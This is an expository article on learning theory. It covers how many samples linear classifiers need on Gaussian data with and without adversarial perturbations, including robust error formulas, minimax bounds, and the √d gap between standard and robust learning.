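# How many samples linear classifiers need on Gaussian data, and what this implies for adversarial learning

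## Gaussian data, linear classifiers and robust error

Binary classification means predicting one of two labels, +1 or −1, from an input of d numbers. A learning algorithm takes n labeled examples and returns a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. The classical statistical question is how large n must be for the classifier to be accurate on new inputs. Adversarial learning also requires the classifier to stay accurate when someone shifts each new input slightly in the most damaging direction. This requirement comes largely from image recognition, where accurate neural networks turned out to mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to notice.

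The number of examples that robustness requires can be calculated for Gaussian data, though not for real images, because the error of a simple classifier on Gaussian data reduces to a tail probability of the normal distribution. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used this to prove that robustness can multiply the required number of examples by a factor of order √d, where d is the dimension of the data. Recent work still uses the same data model, including *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026).

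### Two Gaussian settings

A linear classifier predicts sign(w·x), the sign of a weighted sum of the input coordinates, where x is the input and w is the vector of weights. Some versions subtract a threshold t from the sum before taking the sign. The classifier divides the input space along a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in d), so learning theorists also call it a halfspace. When t = 0, the boundary passes through the origin, and *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) calls the halfspace homogeneous.

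In the Gaussian mixture model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is then drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The two classes form clouds of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) allows any covariance. Schmidt and colleagues take Σ = σ²I, which makes the clouds round, and give μ a length of about √d, so that σ alone controls how much the clouds overlap.

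In the Gaussian marginal setting, all inputs are drawn from one Gaussian, usually centred at the origin, and a halfspace then determines the labels, perhaps with noise. "Marginal" refers to the distribution of the inputs alone, without regard to labels. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) analyses both settings. In its marginal version, y either equals sign(θ·x) for an unknown vector θ or takes the value +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x)), which is the logistic model. Other researchers allow arbitrary labels and require only that the learner do nearly as well as the best halfspace, which is called agnostic learning.

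A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of setting matters. Let μ = (2, 0) and Σ = I. The mixture then has one cloud around (2, 0) and another around (−2, 0), with few points near the vertical axis between them. The clouds overlap a little, so even the best rule, sign(x₁), mislabels 2.3% of inputs. In the marginal setting, the data instead form a single standard Gaussian cloud at the origin, with y = sign(x₁). The same rule makes no mistakes there, but its boundary runs through the densest part of the data. An adversary who can move each input by a distance of 0.5 raises the error of sign(x₁) to 6.7% in the mixture and to 38% in the marginal setting. Moving the class means farther apart can bring the mixture error arbitrarily close to zero. The single cloud allows no such adjustment, because 38% of a standard Gaussian lies within 0.5 of any line through its centre. A theorem about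 one setting therefore needs a new proof before it can be applied to the other.

### Standard error, robust error and the adversary's budget

The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input, P[f(x) ≠ y]. The robust error is the probability that some allowed perturbation makes it do so:

P[there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y].

The adversary can always choose δ = 0, so the robust error is never smaller than the standard error. When the classes are equally common, a rule that always predicts +1 has a robust error of one half whatever the adversary does, so a classifier is useful only if its robust error is below one half.

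The meaning of the perturbation budget ε depends on the norm used to measure δ. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, so an ℓ∞ adversary can change every coordinate by ε at once and move the input a Euclidean distance of ε√d, which is 10 for d = 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that neither norm models human perception perfectly but argues that both are useful as mathematically explicit descriptions of a threat.

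This adversary acts only after training. It takes a fresh test input and its label, then perturbs the input before the classifier receives it. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calls this an evasion attack and contrasts it with data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. In adversarial training, despite its name, the learner has clean data. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) explains that the learner simulates the future attack by fitting the model to the worst allowed perturbation of each training input.

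Work on the marginal setting often uses a related quantity, the boundary volume. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, define it as the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. This definition does not use the true label. Robust error is at most the sum of standard error and boundary volume. In the mixture example, the sum is 2.3% + 6.1% = 8.4%, while the robust error is 6.7%. The sum is larger because it counts misclassified inputs near the boundary twice.

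For a homogeneous halfspace and standard Gaussian inputs, the boundary volume is roughly 0.8r when r is small, or 8% at r = 0.1. Nonlinear rules can be far more fragile. The sign of the product of 25 coordinates flips whenever any one of them crosses zero, and its boundary volume at the same radius is 87%. This matters in practice because the leading algorithms for agnostic learning of halfspaces return the sign of a polynomial instead of a halfspace, with no guarantee of robustness. Lange and Vasilyan constructed an algorithm that restores robustness in that case. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) does the same for Gaussian inputs when the learner competes with every function whose boundary volume is at most Kr at each radius r, for a fixed constant K.

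### The robust error of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier one can solve the adversary's problem exactly. Fix a weight vector w. The quantity y(w·x), the margin, is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. A perturbation δ changes the margin to

y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y w·δ.

The adversary controls only the last term, and can make it as low as −ε‖w‖∗, where the dual norm ‖w‖∗ is the largest value of w·v over all vectors v of norm at most 1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best attack is δ = −εy w/‖w‖₂, a step of length ε straight towards the boundary, and across it if ε is large enough. The term is then −ε‖w‖₂, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary can change each coordinate separately, so the best attack, δ = −εy sign(w), shifts each one by the full ε. The term is then −ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is −ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. In general,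 by Hölder's inequality, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Given the label, neither attack depends on x, so the adversary can maximize the classifier's error by shifting every point in a class by the same vector towards the other class. The classifier then errs when the original margin was below ε‖w‖∗.

Up to this point the argument has used nothing about the data. In the mixture model the vector yx follows a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ for either label, so the margin follows a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

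robust error = Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

Bhagoji and colleagues derive this expression for any norm, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that it holds even when one class is more common than the other. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error, which is smallest at w = Σ⁻¹μ, where it equals Q(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)). Rescaling w does not change the error, because only the direction of w affects the predictions.

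In the marginal setting, the attack has the same effect on the margin, but the margin is no longer Gaussian. Take Σ = I, labels y = sign(θ·x), and unit vectors w and θ at an angle φ. The margin is then cos φ·|S| + sin φ·G, where S and G are independent standard normal variables, and the robust error is the probability that this sum falls below ε‖w‖∗. Without an adversary, ε = 0 and the error is φ/π. Even a learner that finds θ exactly has a robust error of about 0.8ε‖w‖∗ when ε is small. Taheri and colleagues prove a more general version of this formula for random labels and correlated coordinates.

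To illustrate the effect of the dual norm in the mixture, let Σ = I and let μ have Euclidean length 3, spread evenly over one, nine or thirty-six coordinates. In each case the classifier uses the unit vector w = μ/3, which gives the smallest possible standard error. The budget is ε = 0.5.

| Coordinates that carry the signal | Mean in each | Weight on each | ‖w‖₁ | Standard error | Robust error, ℓ2 | Robust error, ℓ∞ |
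|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 9 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 6.7% |
| 36 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 6 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 50% |

The ℓ2 adversary always subtracts 0.5 × 1 from the mean margin of 3, so the robust error is Q(2.5). The ℓ∞ adversary subtracts 0.5 × ‖w‖₁, and for a fixed Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm grows with the square root of the number of equal weights. The margin therefore falls to 1.5 with nine coordinates and to zero with thirty-six, where each coordinate's mean equals the budget and the adversary can erase the difference between the classes. Dan and colleagues give two examples in which μ has length 6 and the ℓ∞ budget is 6/√d. No classifier, linear or not, beats guessing when all coordinates of μ are equal, but the best robust error drops below one in a hundred million for large d when only one coordinate is nonzero.

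Small weights also arise from sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. Suppose that only the first of 100 coordinates carries signal, with mean 3, and that the learner does not know this. It estimates μ by averaging yx over n examples and uses the average as w. Each of the 99 uninformative coordinates then receives a random weight of typical size 1/√n. With n = 25, these weights raise the standard error only from 0.13% to about 0.6%. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, however, the robust error is about 12%, compared with 0.3% for the true μ, because the adversary can also exploit the weights on the 99 uninformative coordinates. With n = 2,500, the robust error falls to roughly 0.45%.

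### Sample complexity and the scope of a lower bound

The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples n with which a learner can reach a stated error, standard or robust. The stated error has to be attainable, and in the table above no number of examples would bring the standard error below 0.13%. Many theorems therefore concern the excess risk, which is the classifier's error minus the error of the best possible classifier for the same distribution. In agnostic learning, the comparison is usually with the best classifier in some class, such as the halfspaces. A classifier with a small excess risk can still have a large error. In the 36-coordinate case, the best attainable ℓ∞ robust error is one half, so the rule that always predicts +1 has zero excess robust risk.

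An upper bound on sample complexity needs only one algorithm that succeeds. A lower bound rules out success with too few samples, but only for the algorithms it covers, and the narrowest kind covers just one. Dan and colleagues point out that the averaging classifier just described converges to sign(μ·x) as n grows. That rule is optimal for spherical Gaussians without an adversary but generally not with one, so the classifier's excess robust risk levels off above zero. They saw this in a simulation with 50 coordinates, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and up to 12,800 examples. The excess risk of their own estimator, which they designed for the robust problem, shrinks to zero, so the remaining error comes from the averaging method and not from a limit in the data.

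A bound for a model class covers every algorithm that outputs a classifier of a given form. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, on data whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, every algorithm that learns a linear classifier from too few examples has an ℓ∞ robust error close to one half. The bound does not apply to a classifier that first rounds each perturbed coordinate back to +1 or −1. A bound for linear classifiers cannot support a conclusion about neural networks, because they can learn such a rounding step.

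An information-theoretic bound covers every function that turns n examples into a classifier, however long it takes to compute. The √d result for the Gaussian mixture is such a bound. The theorem must treat μ as uncertain, because if μ were fixed and known, an algorithm could ignore the data and output the best classifier. Schmidt and colleagues draw μ at random from a Gaussian and bound the average error. Dan and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound, which concerns the error of the best algorithm on the worst distribution in a family, here the mixtures with equal optimal robust error. Cryptographic hardness results for halfspaces with noisy labels, by contrast, cover only fast algorithms, and they can rule out all of them even where the examples contain enough information to find a good classifier.

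## How many samples are needed without an adversary

To measure how many more examples robustness requires, one needs to know how many the same data require when nobody perturbs the inputs. Under Gaussian marginals, this number grows in proportion to d/α, where d is the dimension and α is the target error (written α because ε already denotes the perturbation budget). In the mixture model, it also depends on the distance between the class means, and one example is enough when the means are far apart. A bound "of order" d/α omits constant factors that do not depend on d or α.

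### Gaussian marginals with clean labels

Let the inputs come from a standard Gaussian and let y = sign(θ·x) for an unknown unit vector θ. Any learner then needs on the order of d/α examples to reach error α. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, trace this lower bound to a 1995 paper by Long about inputs distributed uniformly over a ball. The two problems are the same because sign(θ·x) depends only on the direction of x, and neither distribution favours any direction.

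The proof starts from the fact that two halfspaces whose weight vectors form an angle φ disagree on a fraction φ/π of the inputs. A set of directions is called a packing if any two of its halfspaces disagree on more than a fraction 2α of the inputs. A packing in d dimensions can be very large, because a random direction falls within a small angle φ of a given one with probability at most of order φ^(d−1). Balcan and Long draw directions at random, delete one from each pair that is too close together, and keep roughly (c/α)^(d−1) of them, where c is a constant.

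Suppose θ is picked at random from these candidates. A classifier with error at most α disagrees with θ on at most a fraction α of the inputs, and with every other candidate on more than a fraction α. Any learner that reaches error α has therefore identified θ. The argument uses only the labels the classifier assigns, so it covers neural networks as well as linear rules.

By Fano's inequality, if the data carry I bits of information about which of M equally likely candidates is correct, any guess is wrong with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂M. Each label provides at most one bit, and log₂M is about d log₂(1/α), so the learner needs at least order d log(1/α) examples.

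This first estimate is too low, because most labels provide far less than one bit of information. Suppose the learner already knows θ up to an angle of order α. Within that angle there are still exponentially many candidates (2 to a power proportional to d) that differ from one another on more than a 2α fraction of the inputs. Nearly all of them predict the same label for an input far from the boundary. Only a fraction of order α of the inputs are close enough for the label to be in doubt, so an average example provides order α bits. The learner still needs order d bits, which takes order d/α examples.

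The formula that Balcan and Long take from the 1995 paper, n ≥ ((d − 1)/e)·(M/4)^(1/(d−1)), gives the same order and follows from a counting argument. Halfspaces through the origin can label n ≥ d points in at most 2(en/(d − 1))^(d−1) ways. For a given set of inputs, the learner's output depends only on the labels, so it can produce at most that many different classifiers, and each is accurate for at most one candidate. A learner that succeeds at least half the time therefore needs at least M/2 possible labelings, and solving for n gives the formula. When M is near (c/α)^(d−1), its (d − 1)th root is about c/α, so the bound is of order d/α.

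To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs a further (1/α)·log(1/δ) examples, up to a constant, because it cannot distinguish two halfspaces that disagree on a fraction α of the inputs until it sees one of those inputs.

Balcan and Long also prove the matching upper bound. Any algorithm that returns a halfspace consistent with order (d + log(1/δ))/α examples has error at most α with probability 1 − δ, and linear programming finds such a halfspace quickly. Earlier analyses of fast algorithms had left an extra logarithmic factor. To remove it, Balcan and Long analyze the learner as if it worked in stages, with the error halving each time. At stage k the error is about 2^(−k), and the useful examples lie in a band of width about 2^(−k) around the current boundary. The learner needs roughly d of them, which takes about d·2^k draws. Each stage takes twice as many draws as the one before,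 so the total is less than twice the number in the last stage, which is of order d/α.

The two bounds hold for every Gaussian centred at the origin with full-rank covariance, and more generally for centred log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. The choice of covariance does not affect the bounds, because a linear change of coordinates turns it into the identity and maps halfspaces to halfspaces.

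The factor 1/α arises because the learner receives labels for random inputs, and most of these labels are uninformative. Balcan and Long show that about d log(1/α) labels suffice for halfspaces through the origin if the learner can see unlabeled inputs first and choose which ones to have labeled. This is close to the limit set by each label carrying at most one bit. For halfspaces with an offset, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) prove in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* that the learner still needs nearly d/α labels unless it has an exponentially large pool of inputs. When one label is rare, the learner must find about d examples of it, and finding one gives little help in locating the next.

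### Gaussian marginals with noisy labels

Suppose each label flips independently with probability η < 1/2. Even the true halfspace then has error η, so the target error becomes η + α. Where a classifier disagrees with the true halfspace, the classifier is wrong if the label is intact, which has probability 1 − η, and the true halfspace is wrong if the label has flipped, which has probability η. A classifier that disagrees with the true halfspace on a fraction Δ of the inputs therefore has excess error (1 − η)Δ − ηΔ = (1 − 2η)Δ.

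The packing argument still works, but each example carries a different amount of information. An example distinguishes two halfspaces only if it lands where they disagree, and then only weakly. The average log-likelihood ratio between them is Δ(1 − 2η)·ln((1 − η)/η) per example. An excess error of α corresponds to Δ = α/(1 − 2η), so the average becomes α·ln((1 − η)/η), which is close to 2α(1 − 2η) unless η is near zero. The total over n examples must again reach order d, so n must be at least of order d/((1 − 2η)α). *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) gives the same expression as the exact order of the sample complexity. With a third of the labels flipped, the learner needs about three times d/α examples, and the dependence on α stays the same.

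When the noise rate η is so close to 1/2 that 1 − 2η is a small multiple of α, the bound becomes order d/α². Agnostic learning allows arbitrary labels, including labels this noisy, so it also needs at least order d/α² examples. That many are enough. A standard uniform convergence result implies that the training error of every halfspace is then within about α of its true error, so the halfspace with the fewest training mistakes is nearly the best one.

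Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma cite lower bounds on the computation needed to find that halfspace, of the form d raised to a power that grows polynomially with 1/α. Fast algorithms for arbitrary labels therefore usually guarantee only that the error is at most a constant times that of the best halfspace, plus α.

Even with random noise, a fast algorithm may need more data than a slow one. Diakonikolas and colleagues found such a gap for halfspaces with an offset. Let p be the probability of the rarer label before any flips, and let the noise rate η be constant. Their efficient algorithm uses about d/α + d/max(p, α)² examples, up to logarithmic factors. For a halfspace through the origin, p = 1/2 and the second term is negligible, so the algorithm achieves the optimal d/α. When p is close to α, the second term grows to d/α².

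The extra term comes from the algorithm's first step, which averages yx over the examples to roughly estimate the weight vector. The true mean of yx points in the same direction as the weight vector, but its length is only about p, up to a logarithmic factor. The sampling error has length about √(d/n), so the average gives a useful estimate of the direction only when n reaches order d/p².

A better first step could remove the need for some of these extra examples, but probably not all of them. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that every efficient statistical-query algorithm needs about √d/max(p, α)² examples. Such an algorithm uses only estimated averages of bounded functions of the data, as many standard learning methods do. When p is close to α, this bound exceeds d/α once α falls below 1/√d. For d = 10,000 and α = p = 0.1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, 10 million examples contain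 enough information, efficient statistical-query algorithms need at least 100 million, and the known efficient algorithm uses 10 billion.

The proof covers statistical-query algorithms and a related class of tests based on low-degree polynomials. Methods such as Gaussian elimination fall outside the statistical-query model, so the result is strong evidence for a gap but does not prove that every fast algorithm has one.

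### The averaging classifier in the mixture model

In the mixture model one can calculate the error of a simple learner directly. Take Σ = σ²I and let s = ‖μ‖/σ be the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes, in units of the noise. The averaging classifier uses the weight vector

ŵ = (1/n)·Σ yᵢxᵢ = μ + (σ/√n)·g,

where g is a standard Gaussian vector. By the formula for linear classifiers with no adversary, its standard error is Q(ŵ·μ/(σ‖ŵ‖)).

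In high dimension both parts of this ratio are nearly constant. The numerator ŵ·μ is close to ‖μ‖², because only one component of g lies along μ. The squared length of ŵ is close to ‖μ‖² + σ²d/n, because g has d components and a squared length of about d. Substituting these values gives

standard error ≈ Q( s / √(1 + d/(ns²)) ).

For the earlier example with 100 coordinates, s = 3 and n = 25, the formula gives Q(2.5), or about 0.6%, as before.

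If n is much larger than d/s², the square root is close to 1 and the error is close to the optimum Q(s). With fewer examples, noise makes up most of the length of ŵ, and the argument of Q is approximately s²√(n/d). When n is of order d/s⁴, this argument reaches a constant such as 2 or 3, and the error becomes usefully small. The power is four because a larger s both brings ŵ closer to the direction of μ and makes the classes easier to separate with a poor direction.

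With d = 10,000 and a target error of 1%, the averaging classifier needs about 1,700 examples at s = 3, 320 at s = 4, 110 at s = 5 and 6 at s = 10. One example is enough at s = 16, and in general once s reaches order d^(1/4). At s = 16 the class means are 32σ apart, while noise puts a single example about 100σ from its own class mean. One example still suffices because its noise spreads over all coordinates and is almost orthogonal to the noise in the next input. Schmidt and colleagues work with s of order d^(1/4), so the standard sample complexity in their comparison is one.

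No method does better than the averaging classifier on spherical data when the direction of μ is unknown. If μ has a fixed length and a uniformly random direction, the posterior probability of y = +1 for a new input x exceeds one half exactly when ŵ·x is positive. The d/s⁴ sample requirement is therefore information-theoretic and applies to every learner, linear or not. *Minimax Gaussian Classification & Clustering* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2017) likewise proves that without enough samples, even the best classifier does little better than random guessing.

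### The minimax excess risk

Once a learner has many examples, its total error hardly changes, and the excess risk becomes the more informative quantity. Li and colleagues give its minimax order for spherical Gaussians with known covariance. As Dan and colleagues restate the result, the best learner's excess risk on the worst distribution is at least of order

exp(−r²/8) · d/(r·n),

where r = 2s is the distance between the two class means in units of the noise.

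The averaging classifier attains this order. When d/n is small, its error is Q(s − δ) with δ ≈ d/(2ns). The slope of Q at s is −exp(−s²/2)/√(2π), so the excess risk is about exp(−s²/2)·d/(2ns√(2π)). With s = r/2, this is the minimax expression divided by √(2π). For s = 2 and ten examples per dimension, the excess risk is about 0.14%, in addition to an unavoidable error of 2.3%.

The exponential factor appears because few inputs lie near the boundary when the classes are well separated, so tilting the boundary slightly changes few predicted labels. The angle between ŵ and μ shrinks like √(d/n). Because the error is smallest when this angle is zero, small angles raise it only in proportion to their square. The excess error therefore shrinks like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n typical in learning theory.

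The same classifier is far from optimal under Gaussian marginals. The error there is φ/π, which is linear in the angle φ, so averaging yx leaves an error of about 0.4√(d/n) and needs order d/α² examples even with clean labels. Choosing a halfspace that fits all the labels needs only order d/α. Both settings therefore allow a rate proportional to d/n, but for different reasons and with different algorithms.

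The minimax formula applies only when n is large. With d = 10,000, s = 4 and n = 320, it gives an excess risk of 0.05%, whereas the actual error is 1% and the optimum is 0.003%. Solving the formula for the n that gives 1% error would therefore yield far fewer than 320 examples. The minimax rate describes how fast a classifier approaches the optimum once n meets the d/s⁴ condition for the classifier to be useful at all.

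Both results assume that the learner knows the shape of the noise. A learner that doesn't can estimate the covariance Σ from the data and use Σ̂⁻¹μ̂, which is Fisher's linear discriminant. Dan and colleagues' upper bound, with the adversary's budget set to zero, gives this method an excess risk of order exp(−r²/8)·r·d/n. This is larger than the lower bound by a factor of r², which is a small difference compared with the exponential factor. The bound applies as n grows with d fixed, since otherwise the covariance estimate is unreliable. *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model* (Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen, 2021) shows that linear discriminant analysis is no longer minimax optimal in high dimension.

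### When the covariance has few strong directions

All the bounds so far depend on the full dimension d. Real data often vary strongly in a few directions and very little in the rest, so d can be a poor guide to how many samples are needed. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, prove a lower bound for the mixture model that uses a count of strong directions instead of d.

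Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the noise along its principal directions, and let N(t) be the number of eigenvalues that are at least t. As before, each label flips with probability η. For every learning procedure, and every threshold t ≤ λ₂ with N(t) > 9, there is a mean μ for which the expected excess risk is at least a constant times

(1 − 2η) · min{ t/λ₁, (N(t) − 1)/n }.

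This mean also satisfies ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖ ≤ √(2/λ₁). The bound holds for any classifier. The proof again uses a packing of many possible means in a suitable set and shows that n examples are not enough to tell them apart.

The optimal weight vector is w = Σ⁻¹μ, and the squared signal-to-noise ratio μᵀΣ⁻¹μ equals λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂² + …, with coordinates taken along the principal directions. Because ‖w‖ is bounded, a direction with a small eigenvalue can contribute only a little signal. A learner that ignores every direction with eigenvalue below t loses signal of at most a constant multiple of t. It then has only N(t) weights to estimate, which adds an error of about N(t)/n. The best threshold balances the lost signal against the estimation error, and N(t) at that threshold serves as the effective dimension.

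If the eigenvalues fall off like 1/i², N(t) is about 1/√t, the balance lies at t ≈ n^(−2/3), and the effective dimension is about n^(1/3). Buna and colleagues simulated this kind of decay with 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions. The effective dimension is only about 10 and the predicted excess risk is of order 1%, although the ratio d/n, which is 4, would suggest that learning is hopeless. If the eigenvalues decay exponentially, the rate improves to (log n)/n, close to that of a problem with a fixed number of dimensions. For a round cloud, all eigenvalues are equal, N(t) equals d, and the bound returns to order d/n.

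Buna and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches the optimal rate when the eigenvalues decay quickly and steadily, provided it stops at the right time. They stop it when the weight vector first becomes four times as long as the optimal one. A practitioner does not know the optimal vector's length, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it.

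Stopping early matters because, with at least as many dimensions as examples, some linear classifier fits every training label, including the flipped ones, and gradient descent approaches such a classifier if it runs long enough. In a separate lower bound, Buna and colleagues prove that when the signal-to-noise ratio is of constant size and d grows like n log n, every linear classifier that fits the training data perfectly has excess risk at least of order 1/log n. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of examples. With eigenvalues that fall off like 1/i², early stopping halves the excess risk with about 2.8 times as many examples. The 1/log n bound applies only to classifiers that fit every training label, so other methods may do better.

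A small number of strong directions makes learning easy only if the signal also lies in them. Consider noise with variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A mean of 0.3 along the first gives s = 0.3 and nearly indistinguishable classes, while the same mean along the second gives s = 3. In the second case, a learner that discards the weak direction loses almost all the information that separates the classes. The limit on ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖ excludes this case, where the norm is 30. It also keeps s at or below √2, so the theorem describes strongly overlapping classes whose best standard error is at least 7.9% even without label flips. Long's bound has no comparable restriction on θ, so it retains the full d for every full-rank covariance.

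Sparsity in the mean is a second way to keep the required number of samples from growing with the full dimension. *Minimax Theory for High-dimensional Gaussian Mixtures with Sparse Mean Separation* (2013) studies the harder problem of separating two spherical Gaussians without labels. If the means differ in only a few coordinates, the number of samples needed depends on how many coordinates differ and how far apart the means are. Li and colleagues derive bounds for labeled data under the same assumption. Neither way of reducing the sample requirement works for the spherical mixture of Schmidt and colleagues, because its noise is equally strong in every direction and its mean is a random vector with signal in nearly every coordinate.

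## The first adversarial lower bound: from one sample to order √d

In the spherical Gaussian mixture of Schmidt and colleagues, one labeled example is enough for standard accuracy, but robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations requires on the order of √d examples. The mean μ has length √d and the noise level σ is of order d^(1/4), so the noise in a typical coordinate is much larger than the signal, which has size 1.

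Schmidt and colleagues prove that if σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), the averaging classifier has, with high probability, a standard error of at most 1% after one example. One example is also enough for a robust error of at most 1% when the perturbation budget ε is below d^(−1/4)/4. For ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough.

For the information-theoretic lower bound, suppose that μ comes from a standard Gaussian and that

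n ≤ c·ε²√d / log d

for a certain constant c. The expected robust error is then at least ½(1 − 1/d), so no learner does noticeably better than guessing. For a fixed budget, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of order log d. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, described this model as the only known formal example of an information-theoretic gap between standard and robust sample complexity.

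A reviewer of Schmidt and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS objected that the bounds refer to different error levels, 1% in one case and nearly 50% in the other. The comparison is still sound, because an algorithm that cannot get noticeably below 50% error cannot reach 1% either.

### Why averaging needs about ε²√d examples

The upper bound follows from the angle φ between the learned weight vector ŵ and the true mean μ. Since μ has length √d, the standard error of ŵ is Q(√d·cos φ/σ). The adversary subtracts ε‖ŵ‖₁ from the margin, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ‖ŵ‖₁ is at most √d·‖ŵ‖₂. Hence

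robust error ≤ Q( √d·(cos φ − ε)/σ ).

With σ of order d^(1/4), the factor √d/σ is also of order d^(1/4). A low standard error therefore needs cos φ to be only a few multiples of d^(−1/4), so ŵ can be almost perpendicular to μ. By this inequality, the robust error is low only if cos φ exceeds ε, which does not shrink as d grows.

After n examples, cos φ is close to 1/√(1 + σ²/n). With one example, it is about 1/σ, or order d^(−1/4), which is enough for standard accuracy but too small to exceed a fixed ε when d is large. The learner needs n ≥ ε²σ²/(1 − ε²) to raise cos φ to ε, and this is of order √d because σ² is.

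The Cauchy–Schwarz step somewhat overestimates the ℓ1 norm unless all weights have the same size. Weights that are mostly Gaussian noise have an ℓ1 norm of about 0.8√d·‖ŵ‖₂, so the averaging classifier begins to beat guessing at about n = 0.64ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues state a stricter condition, n ≥ 64ε²√d for σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32. At the largest noise level this allows, their condition requires about 100,000 times as many examples as the estimate above. Their theorem gives the right growth in d, but it doesn't predict how many examples a particular problem needs.

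General bounds based on margins are too loose to show the gap between standard and robust learning. For a support vector machine, which picks the linear classifier farthest from the training points, a textbook bound on the standard error is of order √((R/γ)²/n), where R is the length of the inputs and γ is their distance from the boundary. In this model, R is of order d^(3/4) and a typical distance is about √d, so the bound becomes informative only when n is of order √d, even though one example is enough.

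### A worked example with 10,000 coordinates

Let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, let every coordinate of μ be +1 or −1, and let ε = 1/4. The formula for the robust error of a linear classifier then gives these typical values for the averaging classifier:

| Examples | cos φ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.004% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.27 | below 0.00001% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.37 | below 0.00001% | 0.03% |

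With one example, each weight is the true value ±1 plus noise of standard deviation 5, so its average absolute value is 4.07. The weights contribute an average of 1 per coordinate to the margin, because the noise cancels out. The adversary shifts each coordinate against the sign of its weight, so its effects do not cancel, and it subtracts 0.25 × 4.07 = 1.02 per coordinate. The average margin is therefore slightly negative. The error depends on the example drawn but is usually between 45% and 60%.

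A classifier that used μ in place of ŵ would have a robust error of Q(15), which is practically zero, so the 53% is due entirely to having too little data. With four examples, nearly all of that error disappears, even though ŵ is still at an angle of 68° to μ.

### The proof of the lower bound

The example concerns one classifier. To prove a bound that holds for every learning algorithm, Schmidt and colleagues draw the mean μ from a Gaussian and average the robust error over μ, the training data and a fresh input. They then reverse the order of averaging, fixing the training data and averaging over the means that could have produced it.

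Multiplying each input by its label gives zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, which follows N(μ, σ²I) for either label. In each coordinate, μ has prior variance 1, and the average z̄ of the n vectors measures it with variance σ²/n. By Bayes' rule, the posterior distribution of μ is Gaussian with

mean μ̂ = n/(σ² + n) · z̄ and variance σ²/(σ² + n) in each coordinate.

A fresh input of class y equals yμ plus new noise. Given the training data, its distribution is N(yμ̂, τ²I), where τ² = σ² + σ²/(σ² + n) combines the new noise with the remaining uncertainty about μ.

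Suppose that every coordinate of μ̂ is at most ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract yμ̂ from the input, which moves both classes to the same distribution, N(0, τ²I). If a classifier labels a fraction p of this distribution +1, it is wrong on a fraction 1 − p of the positive class and a fraction p of the negative class. Its average error is therefore one half, however complicated the classifier is.

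The last step is to find how often μ̂ is small enough. Over random means and training sets, each coordinate of z̄ has variance 1 + σ²/n, so μ̂ has the same distribution as √(n/(σ² + n))·v for a standard Gaussian vector v. The expected robust error of any algorithm is therefore at least

½ · P[ √(n/(σ² + n)) · ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The largest absolute value among d standard Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 log d), and it exceeds twice that with probability at most 1/d. So the condition in brackets holds with probability at least 1 − 1/d whenever n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d). Substituting σ of order d^(1/4) gives the stated result.

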